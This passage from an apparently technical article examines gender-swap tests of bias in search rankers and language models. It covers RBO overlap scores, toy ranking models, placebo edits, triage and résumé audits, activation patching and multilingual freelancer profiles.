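BM25 leads whether or not the printed headings are right, but the headings affect how worrying the result is. If they are right, the swap changed the cross-encoders' results more than BM25's on the larger set of non-gendered queries, but hardly more on the socially sensitive ones. If they are wrong, the cross-encoders' extra changes were mostly on the sensitive queries.

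Abolghasemi (2026) reprints the table with the same headings and BERT score in *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden University.

### Why BM25 should have scored exactly 1

Apart from their effect on length, BM25 ignores words that are not in the query. Write $d'$ for the swapped version of passage $d$, and suppose that two conditions hold:

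1. No word in the query is on the list of gendered terms.
2. Each replacement exchanges one word for one word.

By the first condition, the swap neither removes a query word from a passage nor adds one. Every query word $t$ therefore occurs equally often in both versions, so $\mathrm{tf}(t,d')=\mathrm{tf}(t,d)$. It also occurs in the same number of passages, so $\mathrm{df}(t)$ stays the same. By the second condition, each passage keeps its length, and so does the average passage. The swap adds and removes no passages, which leaves $N$ unchanged. Every quantity in the formula is then the same for both versions, and

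$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d')=\mathrm{BM25}(q,d)\quad\text{for every passage } d$$

Equal scores produce the same order as long as the software breaks ties the same way both times. The two lists are then identical, and RBO is 1. If this holds for every query, CRBO is also 1.

BM25 scored 0.9733 and 0.9761, so at least one of these conditions must have failed for some queries. Abolghasemi and colleagues do not discuss the shortfall, so the explanations below are inferences from how the test works.

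The annotators excluded queries that refer to a gender, but a query can still contain a word on the swap list, such as a city name that is also a woman's name. The swap would make such a query unusable, and BM25's two result lists for it might have nothing in common.

A few such queries would be enough to explain BM25's shortfall. If all other lists were unchanged, it would take 42 to 47 completely changed lists among the 1,765 queries of QS1, and five or six among the 215 of QS2. This explanation is plausible because the description of the swap mentions part-of-speech tags for handling "her", but not the labels that Hall Maudslay and colleagues used to tell a city from a person.

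Swapping gendered terms may change a passage's length, because some terms may have counterparts of more than one word. Search software also often drops very common words, so a passage would change length if the software dropped "he" but kept "she". The tagging could also have an effect, because a program that splits text into words and rejoins them can change the spacing around apostrophes and hyphens. The search software might then count the words differently.

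The effect on any one score would be small. With the BM25 settings of Rekabsaz and Schedl, adding one word to a 50-word passage of average length lowers the factor from 1 to 0.994 for a query word that occurs once. This can change the ranking only if another passage has nearly the same score, but that may be common among short passages that contain the same query words.

Passages with equal BM25 scores could trade places if the software ordered ties at random or stored the two collections in different orders. For ties to produce the whole shortfall, roughly one in five pairs of neighbors in the top ten would have to be tied and in random order. That seems like a lot, so ties are more likely to explain part of the shortfall than all of it.

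The original and swapped lists could also come from indexes built with slightly different software settings. If the original collection had a ready-made index and the swapped one had a home-made index, the results might differ even if the text were the same. Abolghasemi and colleagues say they used ready-made indexes for some rankers but do not describe how they indexed the swapped passages.

Scores for individual queries would help distinguish these explanations. If the swap changed query words, most queries would have an RBO of 1 and a few close to 0. Ties and small changes in length would produce many scores between 0.9 and 1.

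A ruined query would lower all four rankers' scores, because the cross-encoders re-order BM25's top 1,000 and would also get the wrong candidates. In the QS1 column, BERT's shortfall is 0.049 and BM25's is 0.027, so ruined queries could account for more than half of BERT's. In the QS2 column, BM25's shortfall is between 84% and 97% as large as those of the cross-encoders, so very little of their shortfall has to come from a response to gender.

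Ties and small changes in length would affect the cross-encoders less. Both might change which passages barely enter BM25's top 1,000, but few of those passages would reach a cross-encoder's top ten. A cross-encoder also ranks the candidates without using BM25's scores. If ties explain BM25's shortfall, most of the changes in BERT's lists have another cause, such as a response to the new words. Subtracting BM25's shortfall from BERT's would then understate how much BERT responded to the swap.

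### Later work

The later studies closest to this experiment use parts of it but do not repeat the gender swap. Mousavian and colleagues tested the same kinds of rankers in 2025 but measured only the balance and quality of the results. *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* (2025) presents a newer neural ranker with an adjustable setting for reducing gender bias. It also evaluates the balance of the results, using the 1,765 non-gendered queries and the signed measures from 2020.

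Other studies also compare two lists but change something other than the collection. *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (2025) compares the results for masculine and feminine forms of the same job title. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) compares the lists a language model recommends for two matched versions of a user's situation.

The scores labelled RBO in both studies are not comparable with the CRBO figures. The formula in the job-title study has no persistence parameter and gives every depth the same weight. In a ranking of 1,000 titles, swapping the top two would lower the score by 0.001, compared with 0.1 in the MS MARCO test. The formula in *Fair on the Surface?* stops at the last visible item $K$ and does not extrapolate, so two identical lists score $1-p^K$ instead of 1.

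The CRBO scores cover only BM25 and three cross-encoders built on language models from 2018 to 2020. Newer rankers built on much larger language models may respond more or less strongly to gendered words, and these scores can't be used to predict which.

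## What a high or low overlap score can show

The overlap score depends on how strongly the ranker favors one gender, but also on how close the passages' relevance scores are, how many passages mention a gender, and how much any change of wording affects the ranking. A ranker with a high overlap score may therefore still be affected by gender, and one with a low score may not be biased.

### A toy ranker that prefers text about men

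Take a ranker that scores each passage as

$$s=r+b\,g$$

Here $r$ is the passage's relevance to the query, and $g$ is 1 for text about men, −1 for text about women and 0 for text about neither. With $b=0.2$, the ranker adds 0.2 to the scores of passages about men and subtracts 0.2 from the scores of passages about women. The swap reverses the sign of $g$ and doesn't change $r$, so the score of a passage originally about men falls by 0.4 and the score of one originally about women rises by 0.4.

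| Passage | Relevance | Original gender | Original score | Score after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | Male | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.90 | Female | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| C | 0.85 | Neither | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The order changes from A, C, B to B, C, A. If these are the top three results and nothing below them moves, RBO with $p=0.9$ is $1-0.1-0.045=0.855$, so the test has detected the preference.

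In general, the swap makes two passages trade places only if

$$|r_1-r_2|<|b|\,|g_1-g_2|$$

With $b=0.2$, a male and a female passage swap order if their relevance differs by less than 0.4, and a gendered and a neutral passage swap order if it differs by less than 0.2. Two passages of the same gender never swap order.

### Preferences that leave the order unchanged

A bonus that every candidate receives doesn't affect the ranking, as in the earlier example where every passage was about women. If every candidate passage for "how to become CEO" is about men, the toy ranker's scores all fall by 0.4 after the swap, so the order stays the same and RBO is 1. A real network would respond less evenly. It might lower one passage's score by 0.3 and another's by 0.5, which could change their order. But that movement would reflect only how much the score changes differed between passages, and RBO would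 still be 1 if every score changed by the same large amount.

In some hiring audits, rank measures can miss a penalty that applies equally to a whole group. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) tested a résumé ranker on 100 invented candidates for each of five jobs. Each candidate had a neutral résumé and nine variants, which signaled different mixes of gender, age, distance from work, languages and disability. The audit ranks each variant separately, so in one variant, 100 older women compete only with each other. If the ranker took 0.3 off every older woman's score, none of them would change rank, although they would all fall behind men in a real pool of applicants. The audit's average change in score would reveal the penalty.

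A preference can also have no effect on the order because the passages differ too much in relevance. Say a passage about a woman has a relevance of 0.95 and one about a man has 0.50. The toy ranker scores them 0.75 and 0.70 before the swap, and 1.15 and 0.30 after it. The first passage stays ahead, though its lead grows from 0.05 to 0.85.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found an example of this. They gave a language model, Qwen3-32B, 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, and asked which of the two jobs each person had. Changing a man's biography to a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which multiplies the odds by about 0.6. The effect was far too consistent to be chance, but the log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20 across biographies, so a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer. The swap changed the answer for only 0.7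 percentage points more of the biographies than a neutral rewording did. The same preference could matter a great deal in a task where the log-odds were closer to zero.

When scores are close together, small changes move many candidates. In the résumé audit, the average score rose by only 0.001 to 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the variant, yet candidates moved an average of 4.3 to 5.3 places in a ranking of 100. Some individual scores may have changed by more, since rises and falls cancel in the average, but many candidates probably also had nearly equal scores. Two rankers with the same preference can therefore get different overlap scores if one spreads its scores more widely.

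A third requirement is that the lists contain gendered passages. If only one candidate passage has gendered terms, the others keep the same order relative to each other however large $b$ is. At most, the gendered passage falls from first place to the bottom of a long list, or rises from the bottom to the top, which still gives an RBO of 0.744 with $p=0.9$. If no candidate mentions gender, RBO is 1.

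Averaging over queries makes the effect look even smaller. Suppose four queries in five have no gendered passages near the top, and the results for the fifth change as A, B and C did. The average is $0.8\times1+0.2\times0.855=0.971$, which is within the range of the CRBO scores in the 2024 experiment. This could plausibly happen with QS2, the socially sensitive queries. In the cross-encoders' results for a sample of those queries, passages labeled neutral by humans had about 80% of the rank weight.

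A high score is more informative when the lists contain male and female passages that are close in relevance. If two such passages differ by 0.05 in relevance and keep their order after the swap, $b$ can be at most 0.025. A tester could therefore report overlap separately for queries whose results include both genders.

Saving the scores as well as the order helps even more. In the toy ranker, half the difference between a passage's two scores is its bonus or penalty, and their average is its relevance. For passage A, these are $(1.00-0.60)/2=0.20$ and $(1.00+0.60)/2=0.80$. This works even when no passage changes rank. A real network doesn't separate relevance from gender so neatly, but the saved scores still show how much each passage's score changed.

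### Words that the swap leaves alone

The test can also miss a preference that works through words outside the swap lists. To include these, extend the toy ranker to

$$s=r+b\,g+c\,h$$

where $h$ is −1 for passages with unlisted words that the ranker associates with women, such as "nurse" or "babysitter", and 1 for passages with unlisted words that it associates with men. The swap reverses $g$ but doesn't change $h$. If $b=0$ and $c=0.2$, the ranker takes 0.2 off every passage about a nurse both before and after the swap, and RBO is 1.

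Abolghasemi and colleagues point out that a neural ranker may learn to associate many words with one gender to different degrees, as "a spectrum rather than binary". The swap replaces only a limited number of words at the two ends of that spectrum, so they think their test does not measure everything the rankers have learned.

It is harder to tell when such a penalty is gender bias, because "nurse" also indicates what a passage is about, and passages about nurses are less relevant to many queries. Replacing "nurse" with "engineer" would not show whether the penalty is bias, because it would change the passage's subject along with its gender associations.

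Details other than names and pronouns can reveal a person's gender quite reliably. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested whether language models could infer demographic details from anonymized résumés. Without the candidates' activities, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 0.25 at identifying gender, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With all the cultural and lifestyle markers included, it scored 0.91. Swapping names and pronouns would leave those activities unchanged, so a ranker could still respond to them.

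Words that aren't on the swap list can also lower overlap. For example, the swap changes "her" to "his" in "the nurse hung up her coat" but leaves "nurse" unchanged. If a ranker gives lower scores to unusual combinations of words, passages that fit a stereotype will rank lower after the swap and passages that defy one will rank higher. This response to gender is arguably harmful, but it doesn't mean that the ranker prefers men or women in general.

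### Rankers that react to any edit

A ranker can have a low overlap score without responding to gender at all. For example, the original toy ranker with $b=0$ could have scores that depend slightly on the exact wording. If passage B gets 0.02 extra for its original wording and loses 0.08 for its new wording, its score falls from 0.92 to 0.82, which puts it behind C at 0.85. If nothing else moves, RBO is 0.900. Changing "Mary" to "Susan" in passage B might have had the same effect.

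In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this kind of sensitivity in four bi-encoders from OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral, which they used to match résumés to job advertisements. They changed the name on a résumé and checked whether the résumé dropped out of the top results. On their synthetic résumés, this happened 31.78% of the time on average when the new name implied a different gender and 31.66% of the time when it implied a different race. On a second set of résumés, the figures were 25.47% and 25.40%. Because the rates for gender and race were so similar, the models may have been reacting mainly to the change of name itself.

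Seshadri and colleagues also tested how models respond to changes unrelated to demographics. They replaced names with others of the same race and gender that were about as common in a large text collection, altered ten characters to imitate typing errors, and replaced line breaks with spaces. The models were sometimes about as sensitive to these changes as to changes of race or gender, which the researchers take as a sign that the models are brittle in general. Losing an interview because of a line break would still be unfair to an applicant, but it would not be gender bias.

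### Comparing the gender swap with a placebo

A placebo swap measures this general sensitivity. It is a control edit that replaces words or names without changing gender. A tester could make a third copy of the collection in which John becomes Robert and Mary becomes Susan, and then run the same queries over it. If $C$ is the original collection, $C'$ the gender-swapped one and $C^{p}$ the placebo one, the comparison for a query $q$ is

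$$D_q=\mathrm{RBO}\big(R(q,C),R(q,C^{p})\big)-\mathrm{RBO}\big(R(q,C),R(q,C')\big)$$

A positive value means that the gender swap changed the list more than the placebo did. For the toy ranker with passages A, B and C, the value is $1-0.855=0.145$. For a ranker that reacts equally to all edits, the values should average about zero. Each query gets both edits, so the tester can repeatedly resample the queries to estimate how much this average would vary by chance.

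Yang, Levy and colleagues use the same kind of comparison for language models. In one experiment, they gave DeepSeek-R1 919 medical exam questions and reversed the patient's gender in each. The model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they merely paraphrased one sentence of each question, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the first doesn't show that the model was responding to gender.

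Running the same prompt several times is not a good enough control. Yang, Levy and colleagues also tested two Llama models on 12 combinations of an edit and a medical question. In 14 of the 24 cases, the edit had more effect than re-running the unchanged prompt. In 12 of those 14, the edit's effect could not be distinguished from that of a paraphrase. Re-running is even less useful for cross-encoders and bi-encoders, because they normally give the same text the same score, apart from tiny rounding differences. Their scores may still change a lot when a name is changed.

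### EQUITRIAGE and same-gender name changes

Young and Matthews included a placebo in EQUITRIAGE, their audit of language models that rate how urgently emergency patients need care. For two of the five models, they tried changing only the patient's name, to another name typical of the same gender and race, such as Keisha to Aaliyah. They also tried changing only the gender. A different condition removed the name, age and gender altogether. These are the results for DeepSeek-V3.1 on 9,346 pairs of patient descriptions:

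| Difference between the two versions | Share of pairs with different ratings | Ratio of changes against women to changes against men |
|---|---|---|
| Name and gender | 12.0% | 2.15 |
| Gender only | 11.0% | 1.57 |
| Name only, same gender | 9.9% | 1.02 |
| Name, age and gender removed from both | 11.9% | 1.00 |

A change against women means the model rated the female version of a patient as less urgent than the male version. In the name-only condition, the gender never changes, so the ratio shows only that the changes in rating did not favor either direction overall.

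Changing the name alone altered nearly as many ratings as changing both the name and the gender, so the overall rate of 12.0% is weak evidence that the model responds to gender. The direction of the changes is much stronger evidence, because general sensitivity to wording would produce roughly equal numbers in each direction. The model rated the woman as less urgent in about 8.2% of pairs and the man as less urgent in about 3.8%.

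In the last row, the name, age and gender are removed. Nothing else differed between the two versions of a patient, so they should now be identical. DeepSeek still rated them differently in 11.9% of pairs. Young and Matthews treat the removal as an intervention that eliminated the lean but not the changes in ratings. A simpler explanation is that the model often gives different answers to the same prompt. If it is equally inconsistent when the prompt includes the patient's details, inconsistency could account for almost all of the 12.0%, but not for the two-to-one lean.

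The results for the other model, Gemini-3-Flash, are harder to interpret. Changing the name and gender together altered 11.7% of its ratings, but changing only the name altered 18.5% and changing only the gender altered 19.2%. Young and Matthews suggest that the model's ratings may be more stable when the name and gender match.

However, they ran the combined swap on one online service and the single changes on another. They report exactly enough outputs from the second service to cover the edited versions, so they apparently compared those with original ratings from the first. If so, differences between the services could explain many of the changes, and a placebo is useful only if everything except the edit stays the same.

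EQUITRIAGE also shows that the amount of change is separate from its direction. Nemotron-3-Super changed 43.8% of its ratings after the combined swap and Mistral-Small-3.2 only 12.7%, but both had a ratio of 0.92, a slight lean against men. Someone who looked only at the amount of change would think Nemotron was much more biased.

### A warning from a neutral baseline

The résumé audit by Yashwant and colleagues shows why a result that suggests bias also needs a baseline. The audit made 90 checks, each comparing one measure for one version of the résumés with a fixed threshold. The ranker passed 86 and was borderline on the other four.

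Three of the four borderline results were for nDCG, which measures how near the top a ranking places the suitable candidates. Two variants with demographic signals scored 0.793 and 0.780, and the neutral résumés scored 0.786, all just below the pass mark of 0.80. Yashwant and colleagues write that the neutral result is "not a bias finding at all", because it reflects how well the ranker works in general. The two variants probably fell short for the same reason, rather than because of discrimination, since their scores are within 0.007 of the neutral one.

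The remaining borderline result came from a variant presenting the candidates as older women with a disability. These candidates moved 5.33 places on average, but the average was at least 4.3 places for every other variant, including four that presented the candidates as men. No variant changed gender alone, and none reworded the neutral résumé without adding a demographic signal, so the effect of gender can't be separated from the effects of the other signals or of the rewording itself.

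### Choosing the control edit

A placebo should change about as much text as the gender swap. One that changes too little makes the ranker look more sensitive to gender than it is, and one that changes too much can hide a real response. Yang, Levy and colleagues tested the effect of changing more text by paraphrasing between 5% and 60% of the words in medical prompts. On a question about whether patients could manage at home, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% over that range.

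Matching the number of changed words is difficult for web passages. In the earlier bakery passage, 10 of the 46 words are gendered terms but only two are names, so replacing Rose and Mark with other names of the same gender changes a fifth as many words as the gender swap. Pronouns are the main problem, because "she" has no female synonym. The tester could reword other parts of the passage to make up the difference, but would have to avoid changing words that appear in the query. For example, changing "bakery" to "cake shop" would lower the passage's BM25 score for "how to open a bakery".

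Comparing several gender-swapped collections that use different name pairs, as suggested earlier, provides a partial control. These collections have the same genders and pronouns, so any difference between their rankings comes from the choice of names. The control is partial because comparing them does not measure the effect of changing pronouns.

The type of edit also matters. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* compared several edits to short professional profiles, using a neural ranker that matches the query and the profile word by word. The names implied different races rather than genders.

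| Edit | Example | Average score change, relative to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Name to an invented word | Emily to Zephyrox | 13.7% |
| Name to another name | Emily to Lakisha | 11.4% |
| Institution | Harvard to Stanford | 4.7% |
| Adjective | dedicated to committed | 3.4% |
| Number | ten to another number | 1.5% |

Changing the name has nearly eight times the effect of changing a number, but slightly less effect than inserting the invented word "Zephyrox". Neither comparison is a perfect control, because numbers are a different kind of word from names, and inserting "Zephyrox" removes the only recognizable name in the profile. The study used only five pairs of words for each type of edit and warns that its controls are only partly matched. A better control would be another name of the same gender and race that is about as common as the original.

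Testers should also check that the gender swap changes results where it ought to. When Yang, Levy and colleagues swapped the patient's gender, a model changed 87% of its answers to "Is this patient male?" To check a ranker, testers could use some of the 1,944 MS MARCO queries that Rekabsaz and Schedl set aside because they refer to men or women. If a neural ranker returned the same list for "who was the king of ancient rome" after "king" was replaced with "queen" throughout the collection, testers should suspect that the swap had failed or that the test was not sensitive enough.

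### When the placebo hides a preference

A ranker that reacts strongly to all edits may also have a gender preference that the placebo comparison barely detects. Take a male and a female passage of equal relevance, and suppose that the ranker puts the male one first 60% of the time, depending on the exact wording. If any edit to the two passages gives them a fresh chance of coming first, then:

- A placebo swap changes their order with probability $0.6\times0.4+0.4\times0.6=0.48$.
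- A gender swap changes their order with probability $0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=0.52$.

A preference of 60 to 40 shows up as a difference of only four percentage points in how often the order changes. The direction of the changes shows the preference much more clearly, as in DeepSeek's case in EQUITRIAGE. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of AI résumé screening, found that some models look less biased mainly because their evaluations are unstable or not very informative.

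A null result may also come from too little data. In the larger of two studies in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) made 1,386 comparisons between patients of different races and sexes. None remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests, but their smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions about opioids. They recommend using several names for each group and reporting how often a model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same.

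### Indifference and balance

Even a perfect test of indifference would not show whether the results are balanced. Two small collections illustrate the difference. The mixed collection has four male passages with relevance 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and four female ones with 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55. The mostly male collection has four male passages with 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, and two female ones with 0.60 and 0.55. The table gives the top four results, with RBO calculated over the full lists.

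| | Balanced results | One-sided results |
|---|---|---|
| **Indifferent ranker** | Mixed collection, $b=0$: man, woman, man, woman. RBO is 1. | Mostly male collection, $b=0$: four men. RBO is 1. |
| **Sensitive ranker** | Mostly male collection, $b=-0.2$: two women, then two men. RBO is 0.71. | Mixed collection, $b=0.2$: four men. RBO is 0.59. |

Both rankers in the right-hand column return four passages about men, but the remedies differ. Removing the ranker's preference restores the balance with the mixed collection. The ranker with the mostly male collection has no preference to remove, so someone who wants more women in the results has to add relevant passages about women or deliberately move the existing ones up.

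The sensitive ranker with balanced results from the original collection has an RBO below 1. It prefers passages about women, and after the swap the collection's imbalance also favors women, so all four top results are about women. Making this ranker indifferent to gender would raise its RBO to 1, but its top four results from the original collection would then all be about men.

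## Swapping one document, or the query, instead of the whole collection

Suppose a woman's profile ranks low in a search for freelancers, and she wonders whether it would rank higher if it described a man. To find out, the tester has to swap the gender in only her profile, because swapping the whole collection would also make every competing man's profile describe a woman.

Some researchers swap the gender in a single document and compare only the scores that a ranker gives to the male and female versions. Others place each version in the same pool of competing documents and compare their ranks. Testers can also change the query instead, for example from "nurse" to "male nurse" or "female nurse", and check which of the two gendered queries gives results more like those for "nurse".

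### One swapped passage among unchanged competitors

Swapping one passage can give a different result from swapping them all, as the toy ranker that scores passages as $s=r+b\,g$ shows. With $b=0.2$, it adds 0.2 to the score of a passage about men and subtracts 0.2 from the score of a passage about women.

| Candidates | Original scores | Only the first passage swapped | All passages swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
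| Four passages about men, with relevance 0.90, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.60 | 1.10, 1.05, 0.95, 0.80 | The first passage scores 0.70 and drops to fourth place | Every score falls by 0.40 and the order stays the same |
| One about a man (relevance 0.80) and one about a woman (0.70) | 1.00, 0.50 | The first passage scores 0.60 and stays ahead | The scores are 0.60 and 0.90, so the passages trade places |

When all four passages are about men, only the single swap reveals the preference, because the full swap changes every score by the same amount. When one passage is about a man and the other is about a woman, only the full swap changes the order. The man's passage is more relevant, so it stays ahead when it loses its bonus and falls behind only if the woman's passage also gains one.

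In general, swapping a gendered passage 1 and leaving passage 2 alone changes their order if

$$|r_1-r_2-b\,g_2|<|b|$$

If passage 2 mentions no gender, $g_2$ is 0 and the condition is the same as for the full swap.

Swapping one document or query is closer to the original idea of counterfactual fairness, which compares a person with the same person in another group. It is also easier to do well, because a reviewer can read a few hundred edited passages but not 8.8 million.

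### Scoring three versions of the same passage

The 118 queries in the dataset by Krieg and colleagues cover seven subject areas, including careers, child care, domestic work and appearance. Every query comes with a relevant and an irrelevant passage, each in male, female and neutral versions, which makes 708 documents. Most of the passages come from Google results, but the researchers wrote some of the irrelevant ones.

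The versions differ in a small set of words. "Man", "father" and "he" become "woman", "mother" and "she", or neutral words such as "person", "parent" and "you". Where a passage lists people by name, the neutral version drops the first names and keeps the surnames. Two reviewers judged whether each query is tied to a gender stereotype. They agreed, for instance, that people associate "how to easily clean at home" with women. These labels let a tester check whether a ranker places the women's versions higher for cleaning and the men's versions higher for other subjects. An average over all queries would hide that pattern.

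The neutral versions do not always match the male and female versions in everything but gender. For example, one irrelevant passage for "how to become ceo" is about work-life balance in construction, and its male and female versions end with a sentence about the demands of work that the neutral version lacks. Comparing the male and female versions with each other avoids this problem.

Chen and colleagues scored these passages with five bi-encoders. Many passages got similar scores in all three versions. Where the scores differed, the gendered versions tended to score below the neutral one, and the male version tended to score above the female one.

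The gap between the male and neutral versions correlated strongly with the gap between the female and neutral versions (0.83 to 0.89, depending on the model). The squared correlations show that the two gaps share roughly 70% to 80% of their variation, so most of the difference between a gendered passage and its neutral version seems to be the same for both genders.

Some of the gap between versions of a passage comes from ordinary word matching. For the query "when is a partner too tall?", the neutral version contains the query word "partner", and the gendered versions use another word. Chen and colleagues found this pattern among the passages with the largest gaps. A ranker should score a passage higher for matching a query word, so these gaps are not evidence that the ranker responds to gender.

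If some of the gap does come from gender, swapping the whole collection would not detect it. Take a ranker that scores passages as

$$s=r-a\,|g|$$

This ranker subtracts $a$ from the score of any passage about men or women and nothing from neutral passages. Changing a man to a woman in a passage leaves $|g|$ at 1, so no score changes and RBO is 1. Such a ranker treats men and women alike but returns fewer passages about either. This might help explain why the cross-encoders in the 2024 experiment returned more neutral passages than BM25 but still had fairly high overlap scores. This is only a possibility, because nobody has checked it and the five models that Chen and colleagues tested were bi-encoders.

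### Activation patching

Chen and colleagues traced these gaps through the network by replacing internal values from one version of a passage with those from another, a method called activation patching. They always copied values from the higher-scoring version into the lower-scoring one, one part of the network at a time. If the two versions score $s_{\text{high}}$ and $s_{\text{low}}$, and the lower-scoring one gets $s_{\text{patched}}$ after a replacement, the size of the effect is

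$$\mathrm{PE}=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{low}}}{\sqrt{1+(s_{\text{high}}-s_{\text{low}})^2}}$$

The 1 under the square root stops tiny gaps from dominating the averages. A replacement that completely closes a gap of 3 points gets $3/\sqrt{10}=0.95$, but one that completely closes a gap of 0.5 points gets only 0.45. A low value can therefore mean that the part has little effect or that the gap was small to begin with.

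The direction of copying depends on the scores rather than gender, so the results show where gendered words affect the score, but not where a preference for men comes from.

The path that a gendered word's effect took through the network depended on how the model builds its vector for a passage. Some models take the vector from a marker at the start of the text. In the one such model that the paper describes in detail, the effect passed to the marker in the later layers. Other models average the vectors of all the words, and in those the effect stayed with the gendered word.

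To find which attention heads mattered, the researchers used a related method that traces the effect along a particular path. In the two models they describe in detail, two heads in the last layer had the strongest effect, and three heads in the layer before it had weaker effects. In MiniLM, another of the models, the effect was spread over more heads.

They then replaced the output of each of these heads with its average over the whole dataset, which removes the head's information about any particular passage. The score gaps shrank, most of all between male and female versions, but the largest gaps between gendered and neutral versions did not. Those gaps came from cases like the "partner" passage. The same heads also attended more to query words in relevant passages than in irrelevant ones.

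Chen and colleagues measured the score gaps but not the quality of the resulting rankings, so it is unknown how much switching off these heads would reduce relevance.

Chen and colleagues tried a gentler method, called steering, on 100 documents. They computed the average difference between the network's internal numbers for male and female versions of a document, multiplied it by a factor between −5 and 5, and added it while the network ran. Adding it at the attention heads worked as expected, with a factor of 5 raising the female versions relative to the male ones and −5 doing the opposite. Adding it to the vectors for the gendered words reduced the gap whether the factor was positive or negative. This is odd, since opposite changes should have opposite effects, and they acknowledge that the added numbers may simply be acting as noise.

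There is a way to make a bi-encoder indifferent to the listed words without finding the responsible heads. Let $v$ be the vector for a passage, $v'$ the vector for its gender-swapped version and $u$ the vector for the query. If the ranker stores the average of $v$ and $v'$, then

$$u\cdot\frac{v+v'}{2}=\frac{u\cdot v+u\cdot v'}{2}$$

The passage's score is now the average of its two versions' scores. If swapping a passage twice restores the original text, both versions get the same stored vector, so the whole-collection test would give an RBO of exactly 1.

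Averaging requires the network to process every passage twice, and it builds mistakes in the swap into the ranker. It would also make the ranker less accurate on queries such as "who was the king of ancient rome", because passages about kings and queens would become harder to tell apart. A search engine would need to keep the original vectors for queries that mention a gender. Averaging also doesn't correct a preference for neutral text, or bias tied to words such as "nurse" that the swap leaves unchanged.

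### Freelancers and their twins

*A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) ranked each version of a document against competitors. The researchers work at Malt, a French company, and based their data on patterns in 660,000 freelancer profiles. To avoid publishing anyone's details, they had Google's Gemini models write 4,019 invented profiles in English, French, Spanish, German and Dutch. They also created 200 short searches and 200 longer project descriptions, which they call briefs.

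For 669 of the profiles, a Gemini model wrote a "twin" with the opposite gender marking and everything else unchanged. One of the researchers then checked the twins for mistakes, such as a changed technical term or a changed gender for someone other than the freelancer. The edits cover pronouns, job titles and grammatical agreement, but not names. In French, four of the ten words change when "Je suis un consultant expérimenté spécialisé dans les infrastructures cloud" (I am an experienced consultant specialized in cloud infrastructure) becomes "Je suis une consultante expérimentée spécialisée dans les infrastructures cloud".

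For each query, the test ranks the masculine version of a profile among the other freelancers, then does the same with the feminine version. The other freelancers keep their original profiles and scores. Jouanneau and colleagues compare the two ranks using the mean rank shift and two other measures.

IoU@10, short for "intersection over union", covers the top ten results:

$$\mathrm{IoU@10}=\frac{\text{cases where both versions reach the top ten}}{\text{cases where at least one version does}}$$

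IoU@10 resembles Jaccard overlap, but it counts cases across all queries instead of comparing two lists. A case is one freelancer and one query. If at least one version reaches the top ten in 50 cases, and both do in 40, IoU@10 is 40/50, or 0.80.

The rank-biserial correlation (RBC) shows which gender gains. The tester leaves out the cases where the rank did not change and numbers the rest from the smallest shift to the largest. $W^+$ is the sum of the numbers for shifts that favor the feminine version, and $W^-$ is the sum for those that favor the masculine one. Then

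$$\mathrm{RBC}=\frac{W^+-W^-}{W^++W^-}$$

Suppose the feminine version ranks 3 places higher in one case, and the masculine version ranks 10 places higher in another and 200 in a third. Ordered by size, the shifts are numbered 1, 2 and 3, so $W^+=1$, $W^-=5$ and RBC is −0.67. It would still be −0.67 if the largest shift were 2,000 places, or if the test included another thousand cases with no shift. An RBC near −1 or 1 therefore shows that the shifts have a consistent direction, but they may be rare or tiny.

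Jouanneau and colleagues tested 11 embedding models, which rank documents as bi-encoders. These are some of the results for the briefs:

| Model | Language | IoU@10 | RBC | Mean rank shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 (base) | English | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | English | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.46 |
| E5 (base) | French | 0.20 | −0.99 | 525 |
| Arctic Embed (m) | French | 0.62 | −0.03 | 162 |
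| Qwen3 (0.6B) | French | 0.83 | −0.22 | 106 |
| Arctic Embed (s) | Spanish | 1.00 | 0.02 | 100 |
| Arctic Embed (v2, l) | Spanish | 0.53 | 0.12 | 121 |

In English, every model had an IoU@10 of 1.00, and no model's mean shift on the briefs exceeded 0.46 places. E5 (base) almost always moved the masculine version up and Qwen3 almost always moved the feminine version up, but the shifts were too small to matter to a freelancer.

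This is weak evidence that the models ignore gender in English, because the English twins often hardly differ from the originals, as Jouanneau and colleagues note. "I am an experienced consultant", for example, is the same sentence whether a man or a woman writes it. When English text contains "men" or "women", as in the CEO passage, bi-encoders can respond to those words. In Dutch, the mean shift was 0.00 for all 11 models, which suggests that many of the twins were identical or nearly identical to the original profiles.

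### Large shifts in French

E5 (base) moved French profiles by an average of 525 places, about 13% of the list if all 4,019 profiles are ranked. Nearly all the movement favored the masculine version, which a general sensitivity to edits would not explain.

Jouanneau and colleagues connect this to earlier research on word vectors, which found that feminine job titles are further from their English translations than masculine ones are. The wording of the queries could also contribute. If a client asks for a "développeur", the masculine form of "developer", a profile with the same word will probably match better than one with "développeuse". A woman loses places under either explanation, but if the query wording is the cause, the search company could help her by searching for both forms of the title.

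Arctic Embed (m) also moved French profiles a long way, by 162 places on average, but its RBC was only −0.03. The movement might be due only to the rewording, and the benchmark has no placebo swap to test this. A suitable one would replace "expérimenté" with "chevronné", another masculine adjective meaning "experienced".

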